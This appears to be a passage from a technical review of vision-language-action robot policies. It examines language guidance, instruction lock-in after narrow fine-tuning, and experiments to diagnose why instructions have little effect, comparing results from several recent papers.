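### Is guidance on language unstable?

Park and colleagues argue that guiding a VLA by removing the instruction often makes its behaviour unstable, because even subtle differences in wording can change the actions a lot. They cite two papers for this. *HybridVLA* (2025) leaves guidance out to keep the arm stable, and refers to *RDT-1B* (2024). *RDT-1B* hides each type of input with a probability of 10% during training, which is the preparation needed for guidance on language.

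The experiments in *ACG* itself show little sign of instability. Park and colleagues fine-tuned GR00T N1, an early version of NVIDIA's model, with 10% instruction dropout and used language guidance as one of their baselines. Their own method, Action Coherence Guidance, uses the same extrapolation to make successive commands fit together better. It moves away from a prediction that keeps the instruction but comes from a deliberately damaged network, in which three of the eight self-attention layers no longer let the positions in a chunk exchange information. The first four rows of the table give task scores in percent. In the last row, lower numbers mean smoother movement.

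| | Ordinary GR00T N1 | Guidance on language | Action Coherence Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa (simulated kitchen tasks) | 32.6 | 35.0 | 39.3 |
| DexMimicGen (simulated two-armed tasks) | 40.6 | 41.5 | 44.0 |
| Placing three strawberries, real robot | 43.6 | 50.0 | 74.4 |
| Tic-tac-toe, real robot | 38.3 | 43.3 | 56.7 |
| Jerk in the strawberry task (1,000 rad/s³) | 1.353 | 1.317 | 1.156 |

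Guidance on language scored slightly higher than the ordinary model in every test and did not make the arm measurably jerkier. Except on DexMimicGen, the gains were between one and two times the standard deviation across the three repeats of each experiment, and the extra fine-tuning could have produced part of them. The scores are weak evidence about instruction following. Park and colleagues trained a separate policy for each real-robot task, so those policies never had to use the instruction to distinguish between tasks. The difference between the two predictions could depend only on whether familiar text was present.

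In *ACG*, the words seem to change the actions too much, while in Fang and colleagues' account they seem to change them too little. Both can be true of different policies and scenes. Where the words already have a large effect, extrapolation overshoots, as in the example that ended at −4.6. Where the scene mostly determines the actions, a moderate scale can help. Fang and colleagues also found that manipulation got worse at large scales, which agrees with the warning in *ACG*. They asked for tasks that compete with the scene's usual one, while *ACG* measured ordinary task success and smoothness. A direct test would run one policy on both kinds of task, raise the scale in steps, and record jerk and the first object the robot touches.

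### Other policies that use guidance

At least two other recent systems apply classifier-free guidance on language to their velocities. *Flow-based Policy Adaptation without Policy Updates* fine-tunes a VLA called FLOWER with 20% instruction dropout and keeps the images in both predictions, with and without the instruction. In its Slalom task, the instruction is three integers that specify modes. If the scene doesn't reveal which modes to use, dropout should do relatively little harm on this kind of data.

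*Habilis-β* (2026) replaces the instruction with a learned null token and warns that scales far above 1 can cause overly aggressive motion. To prevent this, it shrinks or stretches the guided velocity to the length of the ordinary one:

v_rescaled = v_w · ‖v_ℓ‖ / (‖v_w‖ + 0.000001)

This rescaling preserves the new direction but removes any extra speed. It can also cancel the effect of guidance. In the example with outputs of 0.8 and 0.2, if denoising starts from noise of 0.6, the first velocity is +0.2 without the instruction and −0.4 with it. A scale of 3 gives −1.6, and rescaling brings this back to −0.4, the same as without guidance. With many action dimensions, rescaled guidance can still turn the movement towards the instructed object, but it can't correct a movement whose only error is being too small.

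Niu and colleagues' frequency-based guidance amplifies the effect of the images together with that of the instruction. RLinf's *RECAP*, a training recipe for π0.5, instead applies classifier-free guidance to a label that marks the better actions in a dataset, by default the top 30%. Raising the guidance scale in *RECAP* should make the robot favour actions with good outcomes, but it doesn't measure the effect of the instruction.

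*Progress-Guided Diffusion Policy for Vision-Language Robotic Manipulation* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) guides a diffusion policy towards actions that should bring the task closer to completion. A learned model predicts the scene after each candidate action, and an estimator scores the progress between 0 and 1. At every denoising step, the program adjusts the action slightly to raise this score. On the CALVIN benchmark, this reduced the average number of steps to finish a task from 90.4 to 77.3, but raised the success rate only from 92.7% to 93.6%.

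The progress estimator also receives the instruction, so the instruction can affect the action even if the policy ignores it. If the robot goes to the instructed object, either the policy or the estimator could be responsible. A tester can find out which by giving them different instructions and then swapping the instructions.

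## Finding out why an instruction has little effect

Guidance can make a policy respond more strongly to an instruction, but it doesn't show why the response was weak. A robot told to take the left cup might take the middle one for several reasons, and more than one can apply at once. The table lists each possible cause with an intervention that changes that cause and little else.

| Possible cause | Intervention | Result if this is the cause |
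|---|---|---|
| The training scene gives the task away | Train on several tasks per scene, with the same amount of data | The policy follows new instructions more often |
| A familiar object attracts the policy | Remove that object and keep the instruction | The robot reaches the instructed object more often |
| Fine-tuning on few tasks erodes earlier abilities | Repeat the fine-tuning while keeping part of the network close to its earlier weights | New instructions work and the trained task still succeeds |
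| Instruction tokens are few beside image tokens | Raise the attention that instruction tokens receive | The actions move towards the instructed task |
| The robot lacks the skill | Ask for the new task in a scene with nothing to compete | The robot still fails |

### Removing the familiar object

Fang and colleagues took the 15 CF-Spatial tasks from LIBERO-CF, removed the object that the training task used, and gave the new instructions again. The table shows the percentage of trials before and after the removal.

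| Policy | Contact with instructed object | Completion of instructed task |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 39.3 → 68.5 | 24.4 → 54.4 |
| π0 | 70.9 → 92.7 | 34.4 → 51.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT (no denoising) | 6.8 → 31.9 | 1.1 → 14.4 |
| Average | 39.0 → 64.4 | 20.0 → 40.0 |

The familiar object therefore accounts for part of the failure. Removing it raised contact by 25.4 points on average, which closed 42% of the 61-point gap to 100%. The removal closed about three quarters of the gap for π0, half for π0.5 and a quarter for OpenVLA-OFT. For completion, it closed only a quarter of the gap on average.

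Even without the familiar object, 60% of trials failed. In about 24% of trials, the robot touched the instructed object but didn't finish, which suggests it lacked the skill to do the task. In the other 36%, it never touched the instructed object. It may have reached for the empty place where the training object used to stand, as Li's experiments with π0 suggest. Recording where the gripper closes would test this.

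The improvement doesn't prove that the policies used the words, either. With one fewer object on the table, a policy that ignores the instruction and grasps whatever looks graspable would also touch the instructed object more often. Running the reduced scene with the old instruction would show how often this happens. Removing an unrelated object instead would show whether any change to the scene has the same effect.

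### How much the training scene gives away

Training a policy without instructions is a direct way to measure how well the scene predicts the task. *LangForce* did this with a model that combines the Qwen3-VL backbone with a GR00T-style action expert. This policy completed 90.2% of trials on LIBERO-Spatial, 99.6% on LIBERO-Object, 86.0% on LIBERO-Long and 9.8% on LIBERO-Goal. With instructions, the same design scored between 92.0% and 98.8% on every suite.

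Outside LIBERO-Goal, these scores are much higher than the scores π0.5 got when Fang and colleagues removed its instructions at test time. The models differ, but the scene alone provides nearly enough information, so part of π0.5's drop in score probably came from the unfamiliar input.

The same comparison on 24 simulated kitchen tasks from RoboCasa gave success rates of 44.7% without instructions and 47.8% with them. With 50 trials per task, chance could explain that difference.

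If the scene gives the task away, training data with several tasks per scene should help. *CAST* creates such data from existing recordings, without new robot trials. For a wheeled robot, the procedure works as follows:

1. Divide each recorded path into short segments and label them with simple commands such as "turn left" or "go forward".
2. Train a small diffusion policy to carry out these commands.
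3. At the boundaries between segments, ask a vision-language model what else the robot could have done there. It returns a new instruction, such as "go to the door", and the matching simple command.
4. Let the small policy generate actions for that command, and add them to the data as an alternative ending.

The argument for this method uses the information that the instruction ℓ adds about the action a, given the observation o. If c is the simple command that describes the action, then

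I(a; ℓ | o) ≥ H(c | o) − H(c | ℓ, o)

Suppose the data contains four equally common commands for one observation, and each instruction implies exactly one of them. Then the right side is 2 bits. If every example at that observation has the same command, the right side is zero.

*CAST* tested navigation with 27 instructions in three environments. It reports that the model trained with the added data outperformed VLAs trained without it by 27%, and that the success rate doubled. These can both be true if the gain was 27 percentage points, from about 27% to 54%. On pick-and-place tasks with distractors, the gain over a VLA trained on the standard data was also 27%.

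These gains support the idea that uninformative scenes are part of the problem, but the added data also contains more examples and more varied sentences. A stricter control would add the same number of new descriptions of what the robot did, with no alternative actions. The method also provides no images of what the robot would see after taking the alternative actions, so the policy has to generalise once it leaves the recorded path.

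### Rewarding actions that depend on the instruction

*LangForce* leaves the data alone and changes the training objective. For images v, it aims to increase the log-likelihood ratio

log π(a | v, ℓ) − log p(a | v) = log p(ℓ | a, v) − log p(ℓ | v)

The left side compares the action's probability with and without the instruction. An action with a probability of 0.9 in both cases scores zero. If the instruction raises an action's probability from 0.05 to 0.8, the score is ln 16, or about 2.8. By Bayes' rule, this equals the right side, which measures how much the action helps to predict the instruction.

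A flow-matching policy can't easily compute the left side, so the method approximates the right side with the backbone's own word predictions. It adds 64 learned query tokens to the backbone and passes only their states to the action expert. The backbone is causal, so queries placed before the instruction have access only to the images, while queries placed after it have access to both. The total loss is

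L = 0.7·L_after + 0.3·L_before − 0.1·[log p(ℓ | v, q) − log p(ℓ | v)]

L_after and L_before are the flow-matching losses for the two placements, and q stands for the states of the queries placed before the instruction. Training treats the last term as a constant to avoid raising the ratio by damaging the backbone's language ability.

The bracket doesn't match the ratio that motivates it. The queries in q depend only on the images, so they can't add information about the instruction beyond what the images contain. With the last term constant, the bracket trains the backbone to predict the instruction from the scene. That could still help by protecting the backbone's language ability during fine-tuning. In one example from *LangForce*, the baseline answers a maths problem with gibberish, while the new model still solves it. If this is why the method works, its success is evidence of lost language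 ability more than of uninformative scenes. Adding an ordinary word-prediction loss to the baseline would test this.

| Test | Same backbone and type of expert, ordinary training | With the new objective |
|---|---|---|
| SimplerEnv (simulation, four tasks) | 55.2% | 66.5% |
| RoboCasa (simulation, 24 tasks) | 47.8% | 52.6% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 97.4% | 99.4% |
| Real robot, block in a trained colour | 21/30 | 25/30 |
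| Real robot, block in an untrained colour | 2/30 | 9/30 |
| Real robot, four vegetables | 71/120 | 97/120 |

On SimplerEnv, adding the query tokens without the new objective gave 57.5%, so most of the improvement came from the objective. (The paper's text once gives the final score as 63.5%, but the four task scores average 66.5%.)

The vegetable result is a clear improvement, but the theory does not easily explain it. The training data had 100 demonstrations for each of the four vegetables in the same scene, so the scene did not reveal the task. Better grasping could also raise the success rate. Counting how often the gripper touched the requested vegetable first would help distinguish better grasping from better instruction following.

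*LangForce* also measured how well each model predicted LIBERO-Goal's instructions from images alone. The average loss was 8.51 nats per token for the baseline and 9.47 for the new model, and the paper interprets the higher loss as a sign that the new model keeps the proper uncertainty about the task. But a model that gave each of the ten instructions a probability of 1/10 would have a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, for a whole instruction. Both models' losses are so far above this that they mostly reflect how badly the models predict text.

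### Few instruction tokens among many image tokens

Having far fewer instruction tokens than image tokens can't fully explain why an instruction has little effect. π0.5 also has this imbalance on LIBERO-Goal, yet its success there depends almost entirely on the instruction. The imbalance could still matter when the scene favours another task.

One test is to increase the attention given to the instruction tokens. Adding ln m to a token's attention score multiplies its weight relative to the other tokens by m. This is equivalent to repeating the token m times with the same key and value, but it doesn't shift any positions. If the instruction tokens get 2% of the attention, setting m to 10 raises their share to about 17%. A tester can increase m in steps, separately in the backbone and the action expert, and measure how far the action moves towards the instructed one. As a control, the tester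 can make the same change to irrelevant text tokens.

### Fine-tuning on a single instruction

In *Breaking Lock-In*, Huang, Shao and colleagues (2026) studied an extreme case of narrow training. They fine-tuned the base version of π0.5 separately on each of eight tasks, with 80 to 100 demonstrations and only one instruction per task. For seven of the tasks, they then tested the policy with a new instruction. They call the resulting failure lock-in and distinguish two forms. In concept lock-in, the policy keeps choosing the object it was trained on, such as the green mug when told to move the red one. In spatial lock-in, it keeps going to the location it was trained on, for example choosing the right cup when told to move the left one.

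Their remedy has two parts. During fine-tuning, a penalty keeps the visual encoder, the part that turns images into tokens, close to its earlier weights:

L = L_imitation + λ·‖θ − θ_pre‖²

θ and θ_pre are the encoder's current and earlier weights. At test time, guidance on the velocities uses the trained instruction in place of the null instruction. This amplifies the difference between, for example, "left cup" and "right cup".

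The table shows total successes across tasks, with 20 trials per task. New colours count as new objects, and in the door task, the requested door has a different picture and is also in a different place.

| Version | Trained instructions (140 trials) | New object (60) | New place (60) | New door (20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty and guidance | 136 | 55 | 38 | 13 |
| Penalty only | 137 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
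| Guidance only | 132 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Frozen visual encoder and guidance | 120 | 43 | 21 | 4 |
| RETAIN (average of old and new weights) | 131 | 9 | 2 | 1 |

With the penalty alone, the policy followed 50 of 60 instructions for new objects, even though nothing in its fine-tuning data required it to use the words. Its response to those words must have come from earlier training. This is good evidence that narrow fine-tuning erodes an ability the policy already had, and it contradicts the stronger claim in *LangForce* that a policy can't depend on the instruction if the scene predicts it.

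The robot needed both the penalty and guidance to follow instructions for a new place. Guidance doesn't change the weights, so the policy trained with the penalty could already reach many of the new places but failed to select them without guidance. When Huang and colleagues replaced "right plate" with the meaningless "write plate", the robot went back to the left plate. So guidance apparently needs a meaningful instruction and does more than push the arm away from its trained target.

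A policy may have trouble with "left" and "right" even without narrow fine-tuning. A version of π0.5 fine-tuned on DROID, a large and varied robot dataset, succeeded in 11 of 20 trials when told to move the left cup and 8 of 20 when told to move the right one. Huang and colleagues compare this to switching randomly between the cups.

### Visual encoder or action pathway?

Huang and colleagues blame concept lock-in on drift in the visual encoder. If the encoder's features no longer distinguish the objects properly, the rest of the network can't match the words to the image. Grant and colleagues disagree, arguing that grounding is intact because their probes reach over 99% accuracy, and that the fault must therefore lie later, in the action pathway.

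Those probes don't settle the question, because they only classify the type of prompt. A model could encode the prompt type perfectly without locating the red mug in the image. The two groups also tested different checkpoints. LIBERO fine-tuning covers many tasks, while each policy with lock-in was trained on a single instruction, so the encoder could have drifted in one case and not the other.

Grant and colleagues have other, indirect evidence that fine-tuning mainly changes late layers. They gave identical images to OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT and compared the models' average states in each layer. The cosine similarity was above 0.999 in layers 1 to 15 and fell to between 0.917 and 0.938 in the last layer. The evidence is indirect because it compares two fine-tuned models rather than one model before and after fine-tuning. The two models also have different action outputs, and neither model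 denoises. Similarity was also lower in layer 0, the closest to the visual encoder, than in the middle layers, at 0.970 to 0.989.

The evidence that drift is the cause is also incomplete. Freezing the encoder prevents all drift, but the frozen version followed fewer new instructions than the version with the penalty. It also did worse on the trained instructions, so some of that difference reflects poorer skill. For new places, the version with only the penalty succeeded in none of 60 trials, so preserving the encoder was not enough. Adding guidance to the same weights produced 38 successes, so the instruction was affecting the expert's output, but too weakly. Huang and colleagues' results therefore suggest a problem in the encoder for objects, and an additional problem after the encoder for places.

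Exchanging parts between two policies would separate the explanations:

1. Fine-tune π0.5 twice on the same single-instruction data, once with the penalty on the visual encoder and once without.
2. Build two hybrids, each with the encoder from one policy and everything else from the other.
3. Test all four policies without guidance on new objects, from the same start states and noise.

If encoder drift is the cause, the hybrid with the preserved encoder should follow new instructions and the other hybrid should not. If the problem is in the action pathway, whether a hybrid follows new instructions should depend on where the rest of its network came from. The parts of a hybrid may not work together, so each hybrid must also pass a test with the trained instruction. If the problem is after the encoder, swapping the backbone and the action expert separately would then help locate it.

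The result would be easier to interpret with a probe that predicts the position of the named object from the backbone's image states, in scenes where the objects change places. If the probe fails only with the drifted encoder, the information is missing or much harder to read. If it succeeds with both encoders, the later layers don't use the information.

### Fewer demonstrations or fewer tasks?

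A small training set often also covers few tasks, and its size and number of tasks could have different effects. Grant and colleagues cut π0.5's demonstrations tenfold, and the override rate in their injection experiments stayed the same. They conclude that the number of demonstrations alone doesn't affect how easily injected states override the policy, and predict that more diverse data would make overriding it harder. But the injection determines the motion whatever the policy has learned, so the unchanged rate is weak evidence about how the number of demonstrations affects instruction following.

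A more informative experiment would vary the number of demonstrations and the number of tasks separately, and measure redirection, which is how much more often a policy completes a task when instructed to do it. One set of policies could learn a single task from 10, 30 or 100 demonstrations. Another could learn from 100 demonstrations in total, divided among one, two, five or ten tasks in the same scene. All the policies would then receive the same instructions, none of which were used in training. If redirection depends mainly on the number of tasks, collecting more demonstrations of the same task won't restore the instruction's effect.
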